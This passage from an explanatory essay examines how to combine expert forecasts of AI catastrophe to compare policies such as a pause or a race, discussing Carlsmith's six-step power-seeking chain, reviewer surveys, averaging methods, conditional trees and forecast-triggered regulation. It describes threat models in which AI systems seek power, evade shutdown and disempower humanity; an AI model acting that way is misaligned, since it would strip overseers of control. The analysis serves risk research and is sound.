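The covariance measures whether experts with high shares also tend to have high multipliers. We calculate it by multiplying each expert's difference from the average share by their difference from the average multiplier, then averaging the results. X is 13 points and 0.4 above the two averages, and Y is 13 points and 0.4 below them. Both products are 5.2, so the covariance is 5.2, which is the gap between 9 and 14.2.

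An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose both experts also think that a pause would create a new risk of 3 percentage points from a rival. X then expects the total risk to rise from 28% to 31%, and Y expects it to rise from 2% to 3.4%, so both oppose the pause. But the analyst calculates that the total would fall from 15% to 12%, and so recommends the pause.

The error can also go the other way. If X thought a pause would cut the risk by four-fifths and Y thought it would do nothing, their estimates of the remaining risk would average 3.8%, but the analyst would still get 9%. Real experts may be closer to this second case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, an enforced international pause would have reassured nearly all the concerned participants who answered but few of the sceptics. Averaging shares and multipliers separately would then understate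 how much the experts expect a pause to reduce the risk.

The analyst can avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's share by that expert's own multiplier before averaging. Every expert then has to give both numbers, including AI researchers who may know little about arms control.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to split the argument into steps. It estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

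Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The last column gives the median answers of superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
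| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the steps. More optimistic and more pessimistic answers to the six questions gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell which steps Carlsmith now thought more likely.

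Carlsmith does not compare policies, but we can see roughly which steps each would affect. A pause would delay step 1. Making companies liable for harm would weaken the incentives in step 2, and alignment research would make step 3 less likely. Testing before release, or the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies, could prevent the failures in step 4. Step 5 depends on whether people can still shut the systems down. Racing would bring step 1 sooner and make step 4 more likely, since Carlsmith expects reckless developers to pressure careful ones to take the same risks.

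Halving the probability of any step halves the total, but cutting a step by ten percentage points lowers the total most when that step's probability is low. Cutting step 3 from 40% to 30% lowers Carlsmith's total by a quarter, to 3.9%, while cutting step 2 from 80% to 70% lowers it by only an eighth, to 4.5%.

A pause could affect several steps at once, since it would also give alignment researchers more time. But the 2070 deadline can make delay look better than it is. If a pause only moved the arrival of dangerous systems from 2065 to 2075, it would remove them from the estimate without making anyone safer in the end.

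Carlsmith's chain also covers only loss of control, leaving out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Someone could use its six steps to compare ways of preventing loss of control, but not to decide whether a pause is worth the help it might give a rival.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked various people to review the argument. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to a table of probabilities from twelve reviewers, not counting the superforecasters. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 2.8% and a mean of about 17%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest estimate, and wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was "much too low".

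Two of the reviewers arrived at 2% for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave step 1 a 10% chance and step 4 a 95% chance, while an anonymous software engineer gave them 90% and 10%. If both learned that the systems in step 1 could now be built, and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only about 2.5%. (Wallace gave no figure for step 6, so the 17% leaves it out.) AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, and their shared 2% doesn't show how differently they might now see the danger.

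Step-by-step answers also show where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports that the superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. Yet their medians imply a 42% chance that the first three steps all come true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were much more confident than Carlsmith that people would prevent or contain the failures that followed. A government that trusted them would want to protect people's ability to do so, which it could not have learned from the 1% alone.

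The superforecasters also gave step 6 only 40%, and Carlsmith regards that step as largely a matter of ethics. Someone could think that a future run by AI systems might turn out well, or that losing control would be terrible whatever came next. Without step 6, the superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.5% and Carlsmith's probabilities to 5.4%. A reader who disagrees with an expert's values can make this adjustment only if the estimate is broken into steps.

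The reviewers' answers also let us test averaging by step on real estimates. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a probability for all six steps. Averaging their answers to each step and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. The second figure is higher because some reviewers were pessimistic throughout. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, gave every step at least 75%. Averaging by step combines one reviewer's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment. Here it halves the risk, whereas in the famine example it raised an agreed 9% to 25%.

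### Problems with long chains

The chance that steps A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, whether or not the two are independent. But people may find it hard to fully imagine that A has happened, and so give B nearly the same probability as they would without that assumption. Suppose each of five steps looks 50% likely on its own, but each later step rises to 80% once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. Someone who uses 50% throughout will get about 3%.

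The number of steps matters too, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 90% can reach at most about 53% with six steps or 35% with ten. Soares used three steps instead of six, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

Critics call this downward pull the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to check for it by dividing the argument into three steps instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As Carlsmith admits, this was a weak test, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six steps. In reply to a critic of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

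Two groups of forecasters gave both an overall estimate and estimates for each step. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their median estimates for the steps. Part of that gap arises because multiplying the medians can give a different result from multiplying each person's estimates and then taking the median. The gap was smaller in Bates's survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, reported in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Their average direct estimate of the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, once AGI exists, was 23.2%, and multiplying their average estimates for six steps gives 18.7%.

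An analyst may raise the total risk estimate by listing more mechanisms, or lower it by dividing the risk into more steps. In Grace and colleagues' survey, for example, naming loss of control as a mechanism seems to have raised the estimates.

### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain of steps also leaves out any catastrophe that happens without one of them. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2, or a company might release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore describes the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

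Bates's survey leaves out catastrophes that somebody intended, because they would not count as out of control. One of its steps is that nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, to which respondents gave an average probability of 62.5%. In the remaining 37.5% of cases, the chain stops. A policy that prevented all deliberate misuse and changed nothing else would raise this step to 100% and the product of the steps from 18.7% to 29.9%, so a very useful policy would appear to make the world more dangerous. Bates had a good reason to separate misuse from loss of control, since they suggest "radically different strategies for funding decisions", but a funder would need an estimate for each.

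The reviewers and Bates's respondents estimated the probabilities of steps similar to those in Growiec and Prettner's takeover model, but their estimates can't simply replace the model's illustrative probabilities. The model distinguishes between goals that are wrong from the start and goals that go wrong later, whereas Carlsmith's third step, about how hard safe systems are to build, covers both. Someone deciding whether to fund better training or better ways to correct a system afterwards would need a separate estimate for each problem.

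### Counting the ways to survive

Forecasters can also list the ways humanity might survive instead of the steps to disaster. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems arrive, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

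If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, the risk is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is about 66%. This framing makes an optimist defend particular reasons for expecting survival. Missing one makes the risk estimate too high, whereas a long chain tends to make it too low. One missing reason might be a stable conflict among many AI systems that leaves humanity alive, though Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a special case of the fourth safeguard.

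Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that we may not know all the possible futures, or what each available option would lead to, and that a product of probabilities represents neither of these deeper uncertainties. Grossi also argues that, for someone with no idea how reliable each safeguard is, dependence between the safeguards makes the risk higher than it first appears.

The four safeguards call for different policies, and two of them conflict. Anyone relying on detection and shutdown should try to prevent accidents. But Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident may be one of the most likely causes of a ban. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that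 people should let accidents happen, but they suggest that those relying on a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one. They also suggest that these people may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over requiring a licence in advance.

Two experts could easily disagree about what might prevent a catastrophe and still give the same overall risk. Suppose both give scientific barriers a 10% chance of working and safe goals a 20% chance. The first gives a ban 50% and detection 10%, while the second gives a ban 10% and detection 50%. Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives a risk of 32.4% for both experts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 for the first and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 for the second). Splitting their estimates by mechanism would not reveal the conflict, because both experts fear the same mechanism.

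### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The choice of average made only a small difference for estimates of 30% and 10%, but it can make a very large difference with a chain of steps. Bates simulated 5,000 possible worlds by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. About half the worlds had a risk below 3%, while around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates offered as the best estimate of the risk. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, more than ten times as high.

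One low answer is enough to produce a low-risk world. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% for the next step can't raise that total. Bates argues that people overlook this because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

The 1.6% figure may not be the right summary. A commenter in the online discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* called the geometric mean of odds a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, but thought there were exceptions and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had objected to the method. The right choice depends largely on what the simulated worlds represent. If a government thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, its overall probability of catastrophe should be the average of the two, about 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.1%, and a government that relied on it would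 reject many precautions worth taking.

If Bates's worlds represent possibilities like these, the arithmetic mean is the right one for decisions. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% add at least 2.5 percentage points to it, which is already more than 1.6%. The geometric mean is easier to defend if the worlds represent noisy opinions about a single risk. But each world combines answers from different people, so it isn't any one person's opinion. This seems to matter, because some of Carlsmith's nine reviewers were consistently more pessimistic than others.

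Whichever mean is right, Bates's main advice is to spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, for example by studying whether people could contain an AI system that misbehaved.

Taking the geometric mean of probabilities, without converting them to odds, solves one problem with chains, because the result is the same whether we multiply or average first. For experts X and Y, the geometric mean of the shares is 7.5% and that of the multipliers is 0.447, which multiply to 3.3%. The geometric mean of the experts' own answers, 28% and 0.4%, is also 3.3%.

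But geometric means do not add up across mechanisms. In Panel One, the geometric means for loss of control (5.3 points) and for a rival (4.2 points) sum to 9.5, while the geometric mean of the two headline estimates is 17.3%. Arithmetic averages therefore suit estimates split into a list of mechanisms, and geometric averages suit estimates split into a chain of steps. An estimate with several mechanisms, each with its own steps, would need an average that adds up across mechanisms and also multiplies correctly along the steps.

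### Conditional trees

A *conditional tree* avoids some of the faults of a chain. It starts with an event that might happen in the next few years and has one branch for yes and another for no. Each branch can divide again, and each path ends in a probability of catastrophe. A "no" does not bring the risk to zero, so the tree can count risk from routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

The branches also have to be consistent with the expert's overall estimate. If that estimate is 10%, and a warning sign with a 20% chance of appearing would raise it to 30%, then the sign's absence must lower the estimate to 5%. An expert who finds the 5% implausible has to change one of the other numbers.

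The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk.

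The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best one asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of what a perfect oracle would, while the best question from the websites scored 0.28%. The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because their users mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake.

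The experts and the superforecasters both learned a lot from questions about concrete harms, but the experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from expertise or from worry. They also found the method laborious, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write, and recommend asking fewer questions in future.

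Most of the events in these trees are warning signs, not policies. One popular question from the websites was about a policy, restrictions on computing power, but it scored only 0.13% based on the superforecasters' answers. A low score could mean that they thought restrictions were unlikely or would make little difference to the risk. Only the second would be a reason for a government not to impose them.

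## Asking for the risk under each policy

A government mainly wants to know what each policy would do, and it could ask experts that directly. Each expert would give two *policy-conditional estimates*: the probability of catastrophe if the government imposed a pause, and the probability if it raced.

In the two invented panels, the experts would give the figures already calculated for them, and the averages would again favour a pause in Panel One and racing in Panel Two. The analyst would no longer need the risk shares or the multipliers, because each expert would already have combined them. This prevents the mistake of averaging them separately, as with experts X and Y. Experts can also account for a new danger that a policy would create, which no multiplier can represent.

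### Averages and medians

As before, R_i(p) is expert i's estimate of the risk under policy p. If w_i is that expert's weight, linear pooling gives R(p) = Σ_i w_i R_i(p), and for any two policies p and q,

R(p) − R(q) = Σ_i w_i × [R_i(p) − R_i(q)]

The difference between two policies' average risks equals the average of the differences the experts expect. If every expert thinks p is safer than q, the average risk will therefore be lower under p, even in cases of spurious unanimity. The ranking also can't be circular, as a majority vote among three policies can, because each policy has a single average. This makes linear pooling a coherent way to rank policies by risk. The government's mistake was to average headline estimates instead of estimates of the risk under each policy.

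Medians are less reliable. Suppose three experts estimate the risk under the present policy and under a new one.

| | Present policy | New policy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 11% | +10 |
| Second expert | 10% | 9% | −1 |
| Third expert | 30% | 29% | −1 |
| Median of the column | 10% | 11% | −1 |
| Mean of the column | 13.7% | 16.3% | +2.7 |

Two of the three experts expect the risk to fall, yet the median rises from 10% to 11%. The median is the second expert's answer under the present policy and the first expert's under the new one, so no expert expects a rise of one percentage point. The mean also rises, because the large increase the first expert expects outweighs the small reductions the other two expect.

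The median can also miss a large benefit. If the third expert thought the new policy would cut the risk from 30% to 12%, the median would still rise to 11%, while the mean would fall to 10.7%. Most surveys of AI risk publish medians. A median cannot rise if every expert's estimate falls, but readers who subtract one median from another may still get the direction of the typical change wrong. Researchers can prevent this by calculating each person's change before summarising the changes.

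### Imposing a pause and learning of one

A government deciding whether to pause needs to know what would happen if it imposed a pause. Forecasters often estimate instead how likely a catastrophe is given that a pause happens. That estimate can also reflect whatever led to the pause, which may be alarming.

A scenario from a 2023 workshop shows why. The forecasting company Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists for two days, and one team imagined how a lasting pause might begin. In the team's scenario, terrorists in 2026 use an AI model to hack email accounts and cameras and blackmail politicians in five countries with a mix of real and faked material. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow, and the outcry pushes governments towards a pause. Someone who knew only that this pause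 had happened would have good reason to think the world had become more dangerous, even if the pause itself was making it safer.

An invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next two years, and that governments will decide at the end of that period whether to pause. If there has been an accident, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a pause and 20% with one. If there has not, the risk is 5% without a pause and 2.5% with one, so a pause halves the risk in either case. The expert also thinks governments would be 80% likely to pause after an accident but only 5% likely otherwise.

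| | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if someone imposes the choice regardless of accidents | 12% | 6% |
| Risk on learning what governments chose | 6.75% | 16.5% |

Imposing a pause leaves the chance of an accident at 20%, so the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6%. News of a pause raises the chance that there has been an accident to 80%, because the expert gives a pause a 20% probability, and 16 of those 20 percentage points come from worlds with an accident. The risk is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 16.5%. The expert would think a pause a very good idea, even though hearing of one would be very bad news. A survey organiser who asked only about the news could easily conclude that the expert opposed pausing.

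Organisers can reduce the confusion by specifying the circumstances, for example by asking respondents to suppose that the government announces a pause next month for reasons unrelated to any new accident or discovery. This is the right question, though respondents may find the scenario hard to imagine because governments seldom act without a reason.

### Two ways to pool the same answers

The difference also affects pooling the experts' estimates. Suppose expert V thinks a pause is very unlikely and would be followed by catastrophe half the time, while expert W thinks a pause is fairly likely and would go well.

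| | Chance of a pause | Catastrophe if there is a pause | Pause and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert V | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Expert W | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | 10.5% | 27.5% | 0.75% |

The simple average of the conditional estimates is 27.5%. An analyst could instead pool the experts' complete beliefs and then calculate the probability of catastrophe given a pause. The pooled probability of a pause followed by catastrophe is 0.75%, and the pooled probability of a pause is 10.5%, so the probability of catastrophe given a pause is 0.75/10.5, or about 7.1%.

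The second calculation gives W twenty times as much weight as V, because W considered a pause twenty times as likely. That makes sense for an observer who trusted V and W equally and then read in the news that a pause had begun. The pause is much less surprising if W is right, so it is evidence for W's view, just as a head was evidence about the bent coin.

A government that imposes a pause has no such evidence, because its own decision to pause does not show that W understands AI better than V does. If both experts were answering about an imposed pause, their weights should stay equal and the pooled risk is 27.5%. If V's 50% came from a belief that only a disaster would lead to a pause, the analyst has to ask V again about an imposed one. If both experts put the risk without a pause at 20%, a pooled risk of 27.5% counts against pausing, while 7.1% counts strongly in favour.

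### Early questions and forecasts by scenario

Survey organisers have come close to asking for the risk under a specific policy several times. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent about 117 people working on long-term AI risk two questions about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints the questions. One was about losses resulting from "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other was about losses from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

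Bensinger's question about research implies a rough policy, because respondents had to estimate the part of the risk that enough research would remove. The median estimate among the 44 people who replied was 20%, compared with 30% for the question about unintended behaviour. But Bensinger did not say how much research would be enough, so a funder could not tell whether doubling the present effort would remove most of the 20% or hardly any of it.

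The 2023 workshop considered more specific policies, including controls on computer hardware. Participants mostly forecast things that might lead to danger, such as the number of frontier AI developers in 2030. Their median probability that there would be more than ten was 51% or 68%, depending on the hardware policy. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one or two could have moved a median a long way, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. Participants also left open whether fewer developers would make a catastrophe less likely. People who fear a reckless race might welcome fewer developers, but those who fear a monopoly might not.

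The best-known recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, for each of two paths of AI progress up to 2030. On the slow path AI is only a capable assistant, and on the rapid path it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

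| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow and rapid progress are states of the world rather than policies, so an estimate that risk is four-fifths lower when progress is slow doesn't show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk. Progress might be slow because of a treaty, because a war had destroyed the chip factories, or because researchers had run into an unexpected obstacle, and each of these would bring different dangers. If one country paused and the others carried on, progress might still be rapid, with a different country in the lead.

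The estimates also depend on guesses about policy. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So the 10% is not the risk from rapid progress if governments do nothing.

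The definition of catastrophe does not include democracies becoming authoritarian, a danger the panel took seriously. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that this would happen to two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies by 2040. It would count toward the 10% only if it also led to mass death. An expert could therefore support a policy mainly to protect democracy, and the table would not show that reason.

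The fivefold difference by 2100 is also a comparison of medians. Three people who answered 1%, 2% and 10% for slow progress and 10%, 2% and 12% for rapid progress would produce the same medians of 2% and 10%, although two of them expected little or no change. The institute did calculate individual ratios when it asked how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI. The median expert's share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. With rapid progress, dividing the median risk from AI (10%) by the median risk from all causes (15%) gives about the same share.

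### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Two studies have asked experts to compare the risk with and without protective measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the broader of the two, asked 272 experts to consider a "business as usual" scenario and one with "pragmatic mitigations". The table below gives the average probabilities of a catastrophe by 2030, using that study's low threshold for a catastrophe. The last column divides the probability with mitigations by the probability under business as usual.

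| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

Experts expected the same package to reduce the risk from competition between developers much more than the risk from the centralization of power. These answers from real experts imply unequal multipliers, and when multipliers are unequal, a headline average can hide what matters for choosing a policy. But the experts expected the measures to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, so every multiplier here is below 1 and there is no trade-off like the one between a pause and a race.

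One reason may be the scenario's wording. Respondents had to imagine that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". A measure that made things worse would not be cost-effective, so the description almost implies that the efforts would succeed. The researchers kept it very short because they feared that figures such as a percentage of GDP would anchor answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policy packages. Averaging the answers then combines the effects of policies that may have little in common.

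In a narrower study with much more definite measures, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that starts in 2028 and kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual probability at 0.3%.

The experts then supposed that large language models had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus, and the median rose to 1.25%. Next they supposed that two kinds of safeguard were also in force. AI companies would have to keep their leading models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private and protect the models against users who try to trick them into breaking their rules. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material would have to screen customers and orders. With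 both in place, the median fell to 0.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. If these estimates are taken at face value, the safeguards would undo about nine-tenths of the increase.

Answers like these are useful to a government because they tie a specific danger to measures it could require. They remained useful even when the experts were wrong about how soon AI would reach a dangerous ability. Most participants thought that models would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had said that this ability would raise the annual risk to 1.5%, so a government could begin planning for the higher figure at once, without a new survey.

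However, the study covered only one mechanism. Forbidding companies to release their models' weights might make bioterrorism less likely but leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few firms, so someone worried about a seizure of power would want an estimate of that risk too. The study also reports medians, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may not be the change that a typical expert expected.

### Comparing the risk with a limit

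Another approach is to ask how much risk people would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also said how much risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from AI leadership.

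The finding that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit drew attention, but it covers only the 56 people, about half the sample, who gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Another 16% chose the same range for both, so their exact risk estimates could have been above or below their limits. The limits varied greatly. Of those who responded to the question about limits, 35% set theirs below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% felt too uncertain to name one.

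Comparing each person's risk estimate with the same person's limit avoids one fault of averaging, because it doesn't mix one respondent's estimate with another's tolerance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results, describes the limit as people's tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership, so a reader might infer that most of these specialists want the United States to give up the race.

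Their other answers make that doubtful. When asked to rank the main threats from AI to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, for example with biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, while only 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems. Respondents also worried that adversaries' AI could erode American technological superiority. Some written comments emphasised winning the competition, while others favoured putting resources into arms control even if that meant less raw capability.

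Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 10% and sets the limit at 5%, but thinks that American restraint would strengthen adversaries and raise the risk to 15%. That person belongs to the 61% and would still oppose restraint. A limit can show that someone finds the present risk unacceptable, but the organisers would have needed to ask for the risk under each alternative to learn what that person wants done. MIT makes a similar inference from a limit when it notes that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action, but this doesn't establish which action would reduce the risk.

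The specialists' views may also have changed since they answered, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili said the summer's loss-of-control incidents came to light too late to influence their answers. The sample came from professional networks and may include too many people who already saw AI as an important issue.

### Asking which policy would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, objects to p(doom) in a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He argues that people with the same number may have "wildly different models", that most people have no training in expressing uncertainty as probabilities, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. He also writes that "you want action-conditional doom", another name for a policy-conditional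 estimate.

Yudkowsky's suggested replacement asks for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" to prevent human extinction, whereas a policy-conditional question specifies a policy and asks for the risk. One person might answer with a permanent worldwide halt enforced by China and the United States, and another might say that no policy is needed. A government would learn far more about how the two people think AI works from those answers than from estimates of 60% and 5%. The answers are also hard to average, so nobody is likely to combine them by accident.

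One reader of the thread asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since a UN treaty, a US regulation and a rule followed by the leading companies are very different. The same reader asked why a single policy had to be sufficient when several partial measures might work together. Another replied that a package of measures also counts as a policy.

A third reader pointed out that no policy is certain to prevent extinction, and wondered whether Yudkowsky meant a remaining risk of 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Other readers proposed standards. One was a policy good enough that extinction from AI would no longer be the world's top priority, and another was a policy that reduced the risk to roughly that of nuclear war. Two experts with identical beliefs could name different policies because they had different standards in mind.

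The question is also less useful when no sufficient policy is available. Suppose expert A believes that only a worldwide halt would be enough, and the government can choose only between pausing alone and racing. The government could not tell from A's answer which of those A considers less dangerous, so it would still need A's estimate of the risk under each. Yudkowsky's question is more helpful earlier, when officials are listing policies to consider and might otherwise leave out the one that an expert thinks essential.

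### Forecasts that trigger a pause

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes building conditional forecasts into regulation. AI models chosen by a regulator would read the code, training records and research notes of each leading AI company. They would continually forecast the probability of particular disasters if the company's current and planned research continued. If the forecast went above a set limit, the company would have to stop developing more advanced models until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

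The proposal would let regulators act before a dangerous ability appears, instead of waiting for a test or an accident to reveal it. Abaluck accepts that the forecasts are not yet good enough. In forecasting tests, the best language models now predict about as well as the median member of the public, but less well than superforecasters. Humans would therefore check and supplement the models' forecasts until the models catch up.

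These forecasts give the risk under only one policy, carrying on. Suppose a regulator applied the same rule to the invented panels with a limit of 15%. The average risk with no change in policy is 20% in both, so both would trigger a pause. Pausing would lower the average risk to 18.25% in Panel One but raise it to 31.75% in Panel Two. The rule for resuming would not correct the mistake in Panel Two. The forecast risk of resuming would still be 20%, above the limit, so the pause would continue even though resuming was safer.

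Abaluck writes that forecasts of how the risk would change under different regulatory solutions are in principle more relevant to decisions, but does not rely on them because they depend heavily on the details of each solution. Forecasts that assume research continues can show that some action is needed, but they "do not reveal the right action". The trigger is therefore best suited to dangers from the company's own systems, such as a model that could help make a biological weapon, where stopping that company's work is likely to reduce the risk.

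### How exact the policy has to be

Experts can't give useful answers about a policy if each of them imagines it differently, so the question has to describe it in detail. In Abaluck's example of a properly specified forecast, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to general customers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The forecaster estimates the chance that an incident kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial contributing cause.

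To measure the effect of the safeguards, a regulator would also need a forecast of the risk if OpenAI released the same model with them. Even then, a forecaster might treat the missing safeguards as a sign of a careless company or a weak regulator, and so expect other things to go wrong too. The regulator would have to tell forecasters to assume the two cases are otherwise alike.

Precise conditions can also exclude events that closely resemble the ones they describe. Two days after Wave 9 of the expert panel closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The panel had just forecast when a government would restrict an AI release, and a newspaper reader would probably have thought this order qualified. It did not, because the question covered only initial releases and the models were already on the market. A forecast about a pause could become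 useless in the same way if the law that passed had one more exemption than the version in the survey.

Covering the likely versions of each policy takes many questions. Four policies, three dates and two possible reactions by China make 24, before anyone divides the risk by mechanism. The national security specialists had more than 70 questions to answer, and only about half of the specialists gave definite answers to the two on risk and tolerance. A government would do better to ask about the few policies it is considering, in the form it might adopt.

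Wording can also distort the answers, as it seems to have done in Grace and colleagues' survey. "A pause to let safety research catch up" and "a halt that leaves China free to continue" could describe the same law. To measure the effect, researchers could give different descriptions to random groups of experts and compare the results. If the preferred policy changes with the description, the government should not rely on a small difference between averages.

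People can also quote a conditional estimate without its condition. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread wanted people to state the risk if someone built superintelligence soon with present techniques, separately from their overall estimate. Another objected that the techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds it, and that readers would quote the conditional figure as a forecast of what will happen.

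### Answers that nobody can check

If a government pauses, nobody will find out what would have happened if it had raced. Even the estimates for the policy it chose are hard to test, because one catastrophe, or decades without one, is weak evidence about whether the right probability was 6% or 18%.

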